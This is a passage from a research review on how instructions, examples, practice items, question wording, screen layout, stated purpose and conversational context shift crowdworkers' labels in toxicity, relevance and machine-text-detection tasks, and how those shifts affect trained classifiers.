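| DuoRC | "How", "how old", "what" or "who" with an auxiliary verb | 70.0% | 85.1% | 84.0% |
| MultiRC | "What" with an auxiliary verb | 14.3% | 38.4% | 41.5% |
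| Quoref | "What is the name" and variants | 36.4% | 57.0% | 60.0% |
| ROPES | "Which" with an auxiliary verb | 42.9% | 74.1% | 20.7% |

Two of these cases are weaker than the others. In ROPES the pattern became more common only in the training data. In MultiRC it appeared in one of seven examples, and the annotators probably didn't need an example to write such questions, because so many English questions begin with "what is" or "what did".

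A small experiment separates the effect of examples from such habits. Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the benchmarks, from instructions with and without examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions about the duration of events when the students saw examples, and in 38% when they did not. For Quoref, "What is the name" appeared in 32% of questions with examples and 8% without. The students also used fewer question patterns when they saw examples, four instead of ten for event duration and five instead of nine for Quoref. People tend to ask "how long" anyway, but the examples made them do it much more often.

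These habits affect the models trained on the data. When Parmar and colleagues trained the smaller version of the language model T5 only on items with the dominant pattern, its average score was 24.5% lower on test items without the pattern than on items with it. The gap shrank to 7% when they trained the model on all the data, and was smaller still for the larger version of T5.

### The mix of answers in practice items

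Annotators who only choose labels have no phrases to copy, but they can still learn from practice items how often each label is right. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, tested this with crowdworkers who judged whether products matched a search query. For the query "iphone", for example, the correct label was "Matching" for an iPhone and "Not Matching" for an iPhone case. Workers first had to pass a training round of 20 items, with corrections when they made mistakes. They then got five more items with known answers for every 20 ordinary ones. The researchers randomly split the workers into five groups and gave them the same instructions but practice items with different mixes of correct answers. "Not Matching" was the right answer for 8% of practice items in one group and 84% in another, compared with 82.67% of items in the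 test data.

Workers who practiced on a set in which 84% of the items were "Not Matching" found 83% of the "Not Matching" results in the test data, while those whose practice set had 8% found 70%. These figures and the reported precision imply that the first group used the label for about 75% of the test items and the second group for about 64%. The practice items therefore changed the workers' labels as well as their understanding of the rules.

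The best mix of practice items depends on whether the dataset's creators will use individual labels or majority votes. Individual accuracy rose from 69% to 79% as the practice mix approached the mix in the test data. But a worker who clicked "Not Matching" every time would have scored 82.67%, so much of this gain may come from guessing the common label more often. Majority votes were most accurate (87.67%) when the practice set had nearly equal numbers of "Matching" and "Not Matching" items, compared with 85% when it resembled the test data. Le and colleagues recommend balanced practice sets for this reason. Only 17 to 37 workers per group passed the training, so the difference between 87.67% and 85% is weak evidence. The steady change in individual labels is more convincing.

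The choice of examples also matters. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) tested examples meant to settle open questions. Annotators looking for images that contain a dog, for instance, may wonder whether wolves, toy dogs and wax models count. Crowdworkers searched the internet for such ambiguous images. The person who had commissioned the labels then decided how to label some of them, and these were added to the instructions with their correct labels. In experiments on six image-labeling tasks, annotators matched the expert key better with these examples than with randomly chosen ones. This fits the previous section, where rules for disputed cases helped more than longer definitions. However, the key records what the person who commissioned the labels wants, and someone building a shopping site may want toy dogs included when someone training a self-driving car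 does not.

### Qualification tests

A qualification test can raise a group's agreement with the answer key even if nobody learns anything, because it removes the people who disagree with the key. In the search experiment, 149 workers did the training and 116 passed. The final labels therefore reflect both what the workers learned and who was allowed to continue. Short tests let some careless people through, since someone who guesses on three yes-or-no items will get all three right one time in eight.

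Using a qualification test to remove people who can't apply the policy makes sense for prescriptive annotation, but in descriptive annotation the same test would remove people whose honest opinion differs from the answer key writer's. In *Blind Spots and Biases*, a position paper without new data, Gautam and Srinath (2024) add that qualification tests may not be enough to overcome annotators' cognitive biases, and that instructions can create such biases themselves.

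### Training people to recognize machine-written text

Researchers can measure accuracy especially well when annotators judge whether a person or a machine wrote a text, because the correct answer is known. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, first tested untrained people on stories, news articles and recipes. Each person judged five texts. They were right 58% of the time when the machine texts came from the language model GPT-2, but only 50%, the same as chance, when they came from its successor, GPT-3.

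The researchers then gave 1,170 new people one of three short trainings before the GPT-3 task. One group read instructions to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style. A second group practiced on three texts and saw the correct answer with an explanation after each guess. The third compared three pairs of human and machine texts, also with answers and explanations.

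| Training | Correct | Guessed "human" | Answered "definitely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 63% | 49% |
| Examples | 55% | 56% | 65% |
| Comparisons | 53% | 52% | 53% |

The last two columns are averages over the three kinds of text, calculated from the paper's results. Only the examples produced a statistically significant improvement overall, and that gain was not significant for stories, news or recipes individually. People who practiced on examples became much more confident but only slightly more accurate. The untrained group had also taken part in the earlier study, so the researchers had not randomly assigned people to training.

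People who read the instructions before judging stories had the highest agreement of any group (an alpha of 0.11), but they were right only 50% of the time. Those who had practiced on example stories were right more often (57%), although they agreed less (an alpha of 0.06).

More feedback worked better in a later randomized experiment with a newer model. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. After every pair, they told a randomly chosen group whether their answer was right, but not why. This group got 65.1% of the pairs right, against 55.4% for the group that got no feedback until the end. The odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each trial in the feedback group, while the other group showed no detectable improvement with practice.

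The feedback seems to have worked partly by correcting a false belief. Participants tended to think that the text they found easier to read was the human one. Without feedback, their odds of answering correctly were 7.9 times as high when they found the human text easier to read, compared with 3.4 times as high with feedback. Feedback also made participants' confidence a better indicator of their accuracy. Those who received none made the most mistakes when they felt most certain, doing worse than chance at the highest confidence level.

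This is good evidence that feedback helps people match an answer key on new items of the same kind. But every machine text came from one model with the same prompt, and the experiment lasted a single session, so it doesn't show whether the skill would last or carry over to text from other models.

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) provides some evidence on detecting text from unfamiliar models. The researchers gave annotators no training or feedback. The majority vote of five annotators who often used language models for writing misclassified only one of 300 articles, while four people with little such experience performed close to chance on the first 60. The researchers recruited four of the five after finding one excellent annotator with a similar background, so the result doesn't prove that experience caused the skill.

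One of the five experts detected between 87% and 100% of the machine articles in three rounds with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the next round, which used the newer o1-pro, the same person detected only 17%, and none when the researchers prompted o1-pro to sound more human. Russell and colleagues explain that this annotator relied too much on signs of informality. The other four did well in these rounds, so the failure did not show in the majority vote. Developers have released many models since, so cues that people learned from GPT-4o or o1-pro may now mislead them.

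Longer practice can also tire people. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants judged news texts written by people and by six language models. Their accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 judgments but fell after about 30, when they increasingly called texts fake.

### Practice without an answer key

No one can look up the right answer for toxicity or persuasion, and many annotators learn by doing the task. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people label techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in invented dialogues. Each person labeled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, and then the first 30 again.

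The annotators became faster and more confident, but their agreement barely changed (alpha rose from 0.319 to 0.327). Agreement rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among psychologists and communication experts and did not change much among the teachers, parents and adolescents. Annotators still changed many individual labels, keeping only about 65% of the techniques they had first marked. Some of these changes may reflect a better understanding of the categories and others may be noise, but the study had no answer key or control group to distinguish them.

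Markiewicz and colleagues also found that language models did slightly better with the later labels as training data. With 30 examples in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.521 with the first set of labels and 0.536 with the later set. But the same annotators had labeled the test dialogues after a meeting that clarified the task, while the first set of labels dates from before it. The later labels may therefore fit the test data better because the annotators were following the same clarified instructions, whether or not their judgment had improved.

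### Calibration meetings

Teams that hold calibration meetings often report higher agreement afterwards. In *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025), two annotators sorted statements from supportive conversations into nine categories of psychological defense. They met after each of four practice rounds to discuss disagreements and update the rules. Kappa rose from 0.426 in the second round, after the team had simplified its procedure, to 0.667 in the fourth. It was 0.639 in the full dataset, which suggests that the gain carried over to new conversations. However, both annotators also saw suggestions from an automatic system when they labeled the full dataset, which could have led them to the same answers.

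Meetings can also bring annotators' labels closer to experts' labels, but the gains may be uneven. For *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), five annotators labeled French citizens' contributions to public consultations. After a third of the work, four met to discuss difficulties, and the fifth received a report of the meeting. The annotators' median accuracy in classifying passages as statements, premises or solutions then rose from 0.63 to 0.77, but the mean rose only from 0.64 to 0.66. In *When Reviews Disagree* (2026), annotators looked for contradictions between reviews of the same scientific paper and received feedback based on expert labels. From the third training round, most correctly labeled at least 70% of the contradictions that experts had found. This percentage does not reflect how often annotators wrongly marked passages as contradictions. The researchers also revised the guidelines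 during training, so feedback may not explain the whole result.

A newcomer may also apply a different threshold from annotators who have already worked together. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, the new annotator with low agreement, described in the previous section, found stigma in 66.7% of items, while the two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. These rates don't show whose threshold was right, since the returning annotators could have come to share an overly narrow reading of stigma.

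Discussion also takes time that a team could spend collecting more labels. Pradhan and colleagues describe a method by Drapeau and colleagues in which annotators justify their answers, read an argument for the opposite answer and then reconsider. The method generally made labels more accurate, but Drapeau and colleagues got higher accuracy for the same money by collecting more labels without justifications.

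## Factual questions, rule questions and the stated purpose of the label

Training and calibration meetings change how annotators apply criteria, and the question annotators are asked can also change their labels, even when the item and the criteria stay the same. For example, a forum's owner might ask "does this comment contain obscene language?" or "does this comment break our rule against obscene language?" If the rule forbids only obscene language, both questions should get the same answer. But in *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that people are less likely to say that an item breaks a rule than to say that it has the features the rule forbids.

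Annotators give a factual label when they judge whether a feature is present, and a rule label when they judge whether an item breaks a stated rule. Balagopalan and colleagues call these "descriptive" and "normative" labels. This use of "descriptive" differs from the one in "descriptive annotation", which means collecting each annotator's own view. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, even the annotators who followed detailed guidelines gave "descriptive" labels in Balagopalan and colleagues' sense, because they judged whether a post met the criteria for hate speech, not whether it broke a platform's rule.

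### Four invented rules

Balagopalan and colleagues wrote rules for four settings, modeled on real dress codes, school meal policies, pet policies and forum guidelines. Each rule names three features, and an item with any one of them breaks the rule.

| Setting | Items | Features that break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Photos of outfits | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
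| Meals | Photos of food | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Pets | Photos of dogs | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance |
| Comments | Posts from online discussions | Negative remarks about race, religion or other sensitive characteristics; threats; obscene language |

For each setting, the researchers selected 2,000 items from existing datasets, choosing ones that arguably had at least one of the features. Twenty Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and Canada labeled each item under each condition. One group never saw the rule and only answered yes or no for each of the three features. The other group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

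If a person in the first group had marked at least one feature, the researchers counted that as a verdict of violation.

Suppose 20 people look at a photo of a medium-sized, slightly scruffy dog. Six mark only "large", three mark only "not well groomed", two mark only "aggressive", and nine mark nothing. No feature has more than six votes, but 11 people marked something, so the if-then step gives a violation share of 55%. Another 20 people read the pet code, and seven (35%) say the dog breaks it. A majority vote would keep the dog out of the building on the first group's labels but let it in on the second group's.

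### Size and direction of the gap

Across the 2,000 items in each setting, the share of people who found a violation differed between the two groups by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and about 20 for meals and pets. This average ignores which group had the higher share, so random variation also increases it. Two groups of 20 people would differ by about 10 points on average even if everyone in both had the same 20% chance of finding a violation (calculated for this report).

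The signed average difference is more informative, because random variation in opposite directions cancels out. In all four settings, the people who had read the rule found fewer violations. The difference was less than 8 points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. Chance is very unlikely to explain any of the four differences (p < 0.0001).

Balagopalan and colleagues also tested each item separately. The share of items with a statistically significant difference ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. A test at the usual 5% level flags up to 5% of items even when there is no difference, so the 3.5% is not evidence of an effect on particular comments. With only 20 people per group, though, the test misses many real differences. If opinion on an item is evenly divided, the two groups have to differ by about 30 percentage points to reach significance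 (also calculated here).

The gap was mostly larger for contentious items, which the researchers defined as those with at least 20% disagreement among the factual labels. Among contentious meals, 63.3% had significantly different labels. People presumably agree that a plate of fried chicken contains a lot of fried food, whichever question they are asked, but their answers can vary more for a sandwich with a few chips.

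The researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, which is a weakness of the design. They released batches of work one condition at a time and barred anyone who had worked on one condition from the others in the same setting. The difference remained when they controlled for age and gender, but they had this information for only some of the participants.

### Explanations for the gap

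The people who read the rule also knew more about the situation. Someone may find an outfit revealing when they think of an office but not when they think of a party. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore added a third condition, in which people marked features without seeing the rule but learned what the judgment was about. For example, they read that it was about whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting" or whether a comment was "respectful".

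This information did not eliminate the difference between the factual and rule labels. For meals and pets, it had no detectable effect on the factual labels. For comments, the share of items on which the factual and rule labels differed significantly rose from about 4% to 10%. Missing context of this kind therefore doesn't explain the result. But an annotator who learns that a school bans meals with "high sugar content" may infer that "high" means high enough to justify a ban. The phrase "healthy and wholesome", which the third group read, doesn't imply that. The rule may therefore have changed what people took "high" to mean, without making them more lenient.

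The if-then step could also produce part of the gap by itself, because people who answer three questions have three chances to say yes. If someone wrongly marks each feature 5% of the time, the step will record a false violation in 14% of cases (1 − 0.95³). Two results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. First, people who had read the rule marked 11 of the 12 individual features less often, so the gap also exists before the step combines the answers. But these people marked features to justify a verdict, so someone who had just found no violation had little reason to mark any, which weakens this evidence. Second, in a check on a subset of the items, it made no detectable difference whether people gave the verdict before or after they marked the features. In another check, asking whether an item complied with the rule, instead of whether it violated it, did not significantly change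 the labels.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people weigh mistakes differently when they judge a violation. To call a skirt short when it isn't is only a wrong description, but to say wrongly that someone broke a dress code could harm that person. A simple formula from decision theory shows how this would work. An annotator who wants to keep the expected harm from mistakes low should report a violation only if

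probability of a violation > cost of a false accusation / (cost of a false accusation + cost of a missed violation)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold for reporting a violation is 0.5. If a false accusation is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.75, and an annotator who is 60% sure that a skirt is too short will mark the feature but not report a violation. This explanation fits the direction of the gap and its concentration in doubtful cases, but it fits the differences between settings less well. The gap was smallest for clothing and comments, where the annotator judges something a person wore or wrote. It was largest for meals and pets, possibly because the features in those settings were vaguer.

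Ross and colleagues' survey offers some indirect support for leniency, since people who had not seen a definition called tweets hate speech far more often than they wanted them banned. However, the survey asked about bans, which a person can oppose on principle even if they find a tweet hateful, while Balagopalan and colleagues asked only whether an item broke a rule that someone else had made.

### Models trained on factual labels

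Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on each kind of label, using the image model ResNet-50 for the photos and the language model ALBERT for the comments. They tested every model on new items with rule labels. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate in every setting, and more often predicted a violation where people who knew the rule had found none. Training on factual labels reduced accuracy as much as adding 20 to 40% label noise (errors in the training labels) or removing 50 to 95% of the training data.

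For comments, the researchers also compared changing the labels with changing the model. Replacing ALBERT with the larger model BERT, while keeping the factual labels, raised accuracy by 2.12%. Training ALBERT on rule labels instead raised it by 5.54%. Both numbers are uncertain because the results for comments varied a lot between training runs.

The test favors the models trained on rule labels, since they learned from answers to the same question. If the researchers had used the factual labels as the correct answers, the models trained on rule labels would presumably have missed violations. The result therefore matters only if rule labels are the better target. Balagopalan and colleagues argue that they are, at least when a system automates a judgment that people now make, because it should reach the same verdict they would. They add that many institutions don't establish each fact separately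 before they decide. Juries usually give a verdict without reporting their findings of fact, and US Supreme Court justices vote on the outcome before one of them writes the reasons.

A school could reply that it wants its meal policy applied as written, and that a dietitian could measure the sugar. That measurement might show that the factual labels were more accurate and that the people who knew the rule had let too much through, but the study did not include one. The school would also have to write a more precise rule first, because "high" and "significant" leave the dietitian to decide where the limit is.

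Balagopalan and colleagues suspect that developers routinely use cheap factual labels to train systems that judge violations, but they found few public descriptions of how developers collect labels. Their examples include a system that checks clothing on construction sites and Perspective API, which scores how toxic a comment is. They recommend that dataset creators publish the exact question they asked, and that anyone who uses a model to enforce a rule at least test it on labels from people who judged whether that rule was broken. Such labels cost somewhat more because people took longer to give them.

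### Two questions about the same tweet

Annotators often answer several questions about an item, and the layout of those questions can also change their labels. Survey researchers have studied such effects for decades. For example, people answer differently depending on whether a question asks if the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements on television. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter argue in *Position* that people who collect training data should learn from this research.

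Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, tested how the order of two questions about tweets, one on hate speech and one on offensive language, affected the labels. Annotators called 46.6% of the tweets hate speech when that question came first, 39.3% when it came second, and 41.3% when both questions were on one screen. These figures come from a later paper by an overlapping team, *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023). *Annotation Sensitivity* states that the converse held for the other order, but the percentages don't support this, since annotators called fewer tweets offensive when that question came first (33.8%) than when it came second (35.4%).

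Kern and colleagues ran a larger experiment. They recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of five layouts. All went through the same tutorial, which included definitions and examples, and labeled up to 50 tweets. The 3,000 tweets came from the Davidson corpus, and three people labeled each tweet under each layout.

| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
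|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen, with the option to choose both | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| For each tweet, hate speech first, then offensive language | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| For each tweet, offensive language first, then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

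Annotators used both labels least often when they saw them on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is also the most common in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. They suggest that some people chose one label and moved on, although they could have chosen both. Alternatively, people who see two labels side by side may pay too much attention to the difference between them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The hate speech button always came first on this screen, and Kern and colleagues regret that they did not test the reverse order.

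As in the earlier experiment, annotators found more hate speech when the hate speech question came first, but the difference was much smaller. When the questions alternated tweet by tweet, it was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 7.3 points in the work by Beck and colleagues. Kern and colleagues report the 1.4 points as clearly significant (t = 5.93), but this is hard to reproduce from the percentages, because a simple comparison of two groups with about 9,000 labels each gives a t of only about 2. The effect of question order within a tweet is therefore less certain than the effect of the single screen, which reduced offensive-language labels by about 7 points compared with the layouts that alternated tweet by tweet.

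The tutorial may have contributed to the order effect. It defined offensive language as highly offensive language that "does not meet the requirements of hate speech", which makes the two categories mutually exclusive. But it also told annotators that some tweets contain both, and gave an example. An annotator who remembers the definition and has just called a tweet offensive has a reason to answer no to hate speech. If the definition did contribute, one without this contradiction could reduce the effect, but Kern and colleagues did not test one.

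In the last two layouts, annotators went through all their tweets twice, so they gave half of their answers late in the session. They used each label less often in the second round than other annotators did in the first. Kern and colleagues think that boredom and fatigue may have lowered the quality of these answers, but they did not test this separately. The order of the tweets can also affect answers over a session.

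### Classifiers trained on the five layouts

Kern and colleagues trained a BERT model on the labels from each layout, using 2,250 tweets for training and the other 750 for testing. They trained each model ten times with different random starting points and averaged the results. They mainly measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of positive and negative tweets that a model classifies correctly. On the combined test labels from all five layouts, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.772 to 0.802 for offensive language and from 0.681 to 0.704 for hate speech. The model trained on labels from the single screen was the worst at detecting offensive language.

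The models' predictions differed more than these scores suggest. For offensive language, the four models trained on labels from separate screens agreed closely with each other (alphas from 0.86 to 0.90), but less with the model trained on labels from the single screen (0.68 to 0.75). For hate speech, alphas for all pairs of the five models ranged from 0.75 to 0.84. So a developer who changed only the screen layout would get a filter that classifies some tweets differently, even if its overall accuracy barely changed.

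Some of this disagreement would arise even if the layout stayed the same. Each training label came from one of only three people per tweet, and another three people using the same screen would have given somewhat different answers. The experiment had only one group for each layout; a second group for at least one of them would have shown how much disagreement to expect. The contrast between the single screen and the other four layouts is better evidence, because the same kind of random variation affects all five models.

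Models did not score higher on test labels from the layout used for their training labels than on labels from the other layouts. But on test labels from the single screen, all the models scored worse than average at detecting offensive language and better than average at detecting hate speech. A benchmark score therefore depends partly on the layout its annotators used. Kern and colleagues found no layout that was clearly best, and suggest that dataset creators use several.

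### Telling people that an AI will learn from them

Dataset creators may also tell annotators what the labels are for. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) tested whether people act differently when they know that an AI system will learn from their choices. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Someone who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they consider unfair.

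In the first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half of the offers supposedly came from another person and half from an AI. A randomly chosen group of 110 learned that their answers would train an AI that they would meet in a later session. In every round, they also saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the offer would train an AI. The other 103 were told nothing about training and saw no webcam.

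People who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers, which the researchers defined as $3 or less. The difference was about 0.36 standard deviations (calculated here from the reported test statistic). Rejection rates for offers of $4 or more did not detectably differ.

This result could reflect self-interest, since people who teach an AI to make fair offers may earn more when they meet it. In a second experiment, Treiman and colleagues therefore told one group that only other participants would meet the AI. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as a group that expected to meet the AI themselves. Both groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group did, by about 0.69 and 0.62 standard deviations, which were larger differences than in the first experiment. According to *TRIADS-funded group studies how AI changes human behavior*, an account from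 the researchers' university, WashU, the result was similar when participants learned that nobody in the study would meet the AI.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five such experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). Some participants returned two or three days later (St. Louis Post-Dispatch, 2024) and played again after the researchers told them they were no longer training an AI. Those who had trained one in the first session still rejected unfair offers more often. Treiman and colleagues concluded that the new behavior had become a habit.

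The stakes in the 2023 experiments were tiny. Participants received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was chosen, and less than one cent on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might act differently with more money at stake. The webcam is also a problem, because people who see a camera in every round may feel watched and want to appear principled, whether or not they care what an AI learns. A control group that saw the same camera with a different explanation would have separated the effect of feeling watched from the effect of caring what the AI learns.

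### Leniency, responsibility and strategic teaching

In the experiments on rules, people who knew the rule were more lenient than people who only marked features, whereas in the experiments on AI training, people who thought they were training an AI were harsher towards stingy proposers. Thinking that their answer matters therefore doesn't always make people more lenient. They may lean towards the answer that seems fairer to them, which could mean giving a possible rule-breaker the benefit of the doubt and refusing a stingy offer. This interpretation fits both results, but neither team tested it.

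A sense of responsibility could also make people take more care. In Balagopalan and colleagues' study, the people who judged violations took longer, but they also had to read a rule and give four answers instead of three. People who take more care should also come closer to a correct answer, but we can't check this in the rule experiment or the ultimatum game because neither had a correct answer.

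Strategic teaching means choosing answers for what an AI will learn from them. An annotator who wants stricter moderation, for instance, might mark doubtful comments as violations. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) looked for a selfish version of this strategy. In three experiments, some participants trained an AI that would respond to proposals, including their own, in a later session. They could earn more by accepting low offers, which paid them immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them later. They still rejected unfair offers, and Treiman and colleagues conclude that people relied more on intuition than calculation.

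This is good evidence that people weren't teaching the AI for profit, but they may still have wanted to teach it to be fair. The second session makes that less likely to be the full explanation, because the AI wasn't learning then. A deliberate choice could have become a habit by that point, though. The researchers did not ask participants about their motives. Kool, one of the three researchers, said in WashU's account of the study that people may not have been thinking about the consequences at all, and that the experiment may only have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

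*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) found that the wording of a preference question can change the answers. It also cites these experiments as evidence that annotators sometimes override their own judgment to teach a model a norm. The experiments don't show this, because participants in the ultimatum game labeled nothing and were deciding about their own money, a choice with no correct answer to override. To test the claim on annotation, a team could give two randomly assigned groups the same comments and the same rule, tell only one group that the labels will train a filter, and compare how many violations each group reports. Also varying the stated penalty, from a warning to a permanent ban, would show whether annotators become more lenient as the penalty gets harsher.

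## Showing annotators the surrounding conversation

Annotators can answer the same question about a comment differently once they see what it replied to. *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) lists ten public toxicity datasets, and annotators had any context for only three of them. Context here means the earlier messages in a thread, its title, or the news article people are commenting on. It does not include information about the author or unrelated items that annotators labeled earlier.

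Context can make a comment seem more or less toxic. "My six-year-old writes like that too" sounds harmless on its own, but it is an insult in reply to "I spent all weekend on this article and I'm proud of it." "Get lost, you fool!" looks like an attack unless it answers a question about what the wizard shouts at the end of a play. A news article can also show whom a comment is about. In "send them all home", "them" could mean pupils with the flu or refugees, depending on the story.

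The effect of provocation on labels is harder to predict. If one person insults another and gets a rude answer, some annotators will excuse the answer as self-defense, while others will see two people trading insults. Unless the guidelines cover such cases, showing annotators the parent comment (the one a reply answers) gives them more information but also leaves them to decide whether provocation excuses the reply.

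### Wikipedia comments with and without the parent

Pavlopoulos and colleagues drew 250 random comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. One group of crowdworkers saw only the comment, and another also saw the parent comment and the title of the discussion. Three people from each group labeled each comment, and nobody belonged to both groups. The researchers averaged each group's three answers and rounded the result to "toxic" or "not toxic".

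The group without context labelled 11 comments (4.4%) toxic, and the group with context labelled 16 (6.4%). The groups disagreed on 13 comments (5.2%), of which nine were labelled toxic only with context and four only without it. The researchers report the increase as statistically significant, but a split at least this uneven would often occur by chance (p = 0.27 in a two-sided sign test, calculated here).

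A larger dataset gives better evidence that context led annotators to label more comments toxic on these pages. Crowdworkers labeled 59 of 10,000 random talk-page comments (0.6%) toxic without context, and 151 of another 10,000 (1.5%) with it. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. Agreement between annotators was almost the same in both conditions (alphas of 0.72 and 0.70).

Annotators don't always use the context they are given. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed annotators more of the preceding comments in preliminary tests, the annotators tended to ignore the context completely. The researchers therefore limited the context to the parent comment and the title, and added a question that required reading the parent, which asked whether it was less toxic, more toxic or equally toxic. Only the group with context had to answer this question. Comparing two comments for toxicity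 may make people more alert to it, so the question itself could account for part of the increase.

### The context sensitivity score

Because a majority label can hide changes in individual votes, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, measured the change in the share of annotators:

context sensitivity = share who call the post toxic without the parent − share who call it toxic with the parent

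A positive score means the parent made the post seem less toxic, and a negative score means it made the post seem more toxic. In two of their examples, the post replied to a provocation, but seeing the parent had opposite effects. The first reply accused another commenter of bigotry. Without context, 70% of annotators called it toxic, and none did after reading the parent, which claimed that "they" had destroyed the environment in their own country and were now coming to do the same here, so the score is 0.70. The second reply called someone "such a tattle tale". The share of toxic votes rose from about 37% to 80% when annotators saw that the other person had just called the writer predictable, for a score of about −0.43.

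Xenos and colleagues calculated the score for 10,000 posts from Civil Comments, an archive of comments on news sites. The archive already had labels from people who saw each post alone. The researchers hired five new annotators per post and also showed them the parent post.

| Change when annotators saw the parent | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| No change (score of zero) | 66.1% |
| Less toxic (positive score) | 24.3% |
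| More toxic (negative score) | 9.6% |

When the researchers converted the shares to yes-or-no labels, 94.7% of posts kept the same label. Very large scores were rare.

The 33.9% of posts with a nonzero score are weak evidence of sensitivity, because two small groups often differ by chance. If 5% of people would call a post toxic whether or not they saw the parent, a group of four and a group of five would still produce different shares 37% of the time (1 − 0.95⁹). These group sizes are realistic, although sources disagree about the number of original annotators. Xenos and colleagues report ten per post, while Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, count four for most comments in the archive.

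The direction of the change is more informative. Yue and Vance reanalyzed nearly all of these posts and counted a post as toxic if at least half of its annotators called it toxic. By this rule, 7.2% of the posts were toxic when annotators didn't see the parent and 1.2% when they did. A drop of six points is impossible if only 5.3% of labels changed, so the two papers probably used different cut-offs. The drop is too large to be due to chance, but it might be due to the change of annotators. Those who saw the parent worked later and on a different platform, and they may have been more lenient about everything. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed some of the new annotators to label the posts without the parent.

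### Reasons for changed labels

*Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021) offers a better comparison. Crowdworkers labeled 8,018 tweets without context and again with the preceding tweets, under the same guidelines. The share labeled abusive fell from 18% to 10% when context was shown. It was 6% among tweets with more than five preceding tweets, although long threads may contain friendlier tweets to begin with.

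Annotators who lacked context seem to have relied on swear words to identify abuse. The correlation between profanity and the "abusive" label was 0.77 when annotators saw only the tweet and 0.39 when they saw the conversation. People often swear for emphasis among friends, and an annotator who sees one message can't easily tell this from an attack.

Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, examined every tweet in this dataset whose majority label had changed. They put the number at 1,070, or 12% of the tweets. Of the changes, 81% went from toxic to non-toxic. According to their account, the same group of annotators had labeled the tweets in both conditions, three months apart, which makes a general difference in leniency less likely than in the Civil Comments study. One of the three researchers then sorted the changes by their apparent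 cause:

| Apparent cause | Share of changed labels |
|---|---|
| The context was needed to judge the tweet | 55% |
| The label without context had been a mistake | 21% |
| The context misled annotators into a mistake | 10% |
| The tweet was unclear either way, so the choice was arbitrary | 14% |

If this sorting is right, context was needed for about 590 tweets, or 7% of the dataset. At least a third of the changes (the earlier mistakes and the arbitrary choices) could also have occurred if annotators had relabeled the tweets without context. This matters for the other studies too, since some of the 13 changed labels on Wikipedia probably reflect ordinary inconsistency between two groups of three people. Only a repeated round without context would show how many.

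The sorting depends on one person's view of what is toxic. One tweet called a public figure a disgusting excuse for a human. Annotators labeled it toxic when they saw it alone, but non-toxic when they saw that the conversation was about accusations of sexual assault against him. The researcher decided that the context had misled them. A moderator whose policy allows harsh criticism of public figures could equally decide that the context had helped them recognize the tweet as criticism. Whether context informs or misleads annotators therefore depends on the rule they are supposed to apply, and a second person sorting the same tweets might have reached quite different percentages.

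Anuchitanukul and colleagues also looked at the conversations around 250 of the changed tweets. Where a label changed from toxic to non-toxic, the context was neutral in 69% of cases, and the tweets tended to use profanity for emphasis. Where a label changed from non-toxic to toxic, the most common influence was a negative context (42%). This fits the idea that annotators interpret an ambiguous message according to the tone of the messages around it.

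### Different directions in different conversations

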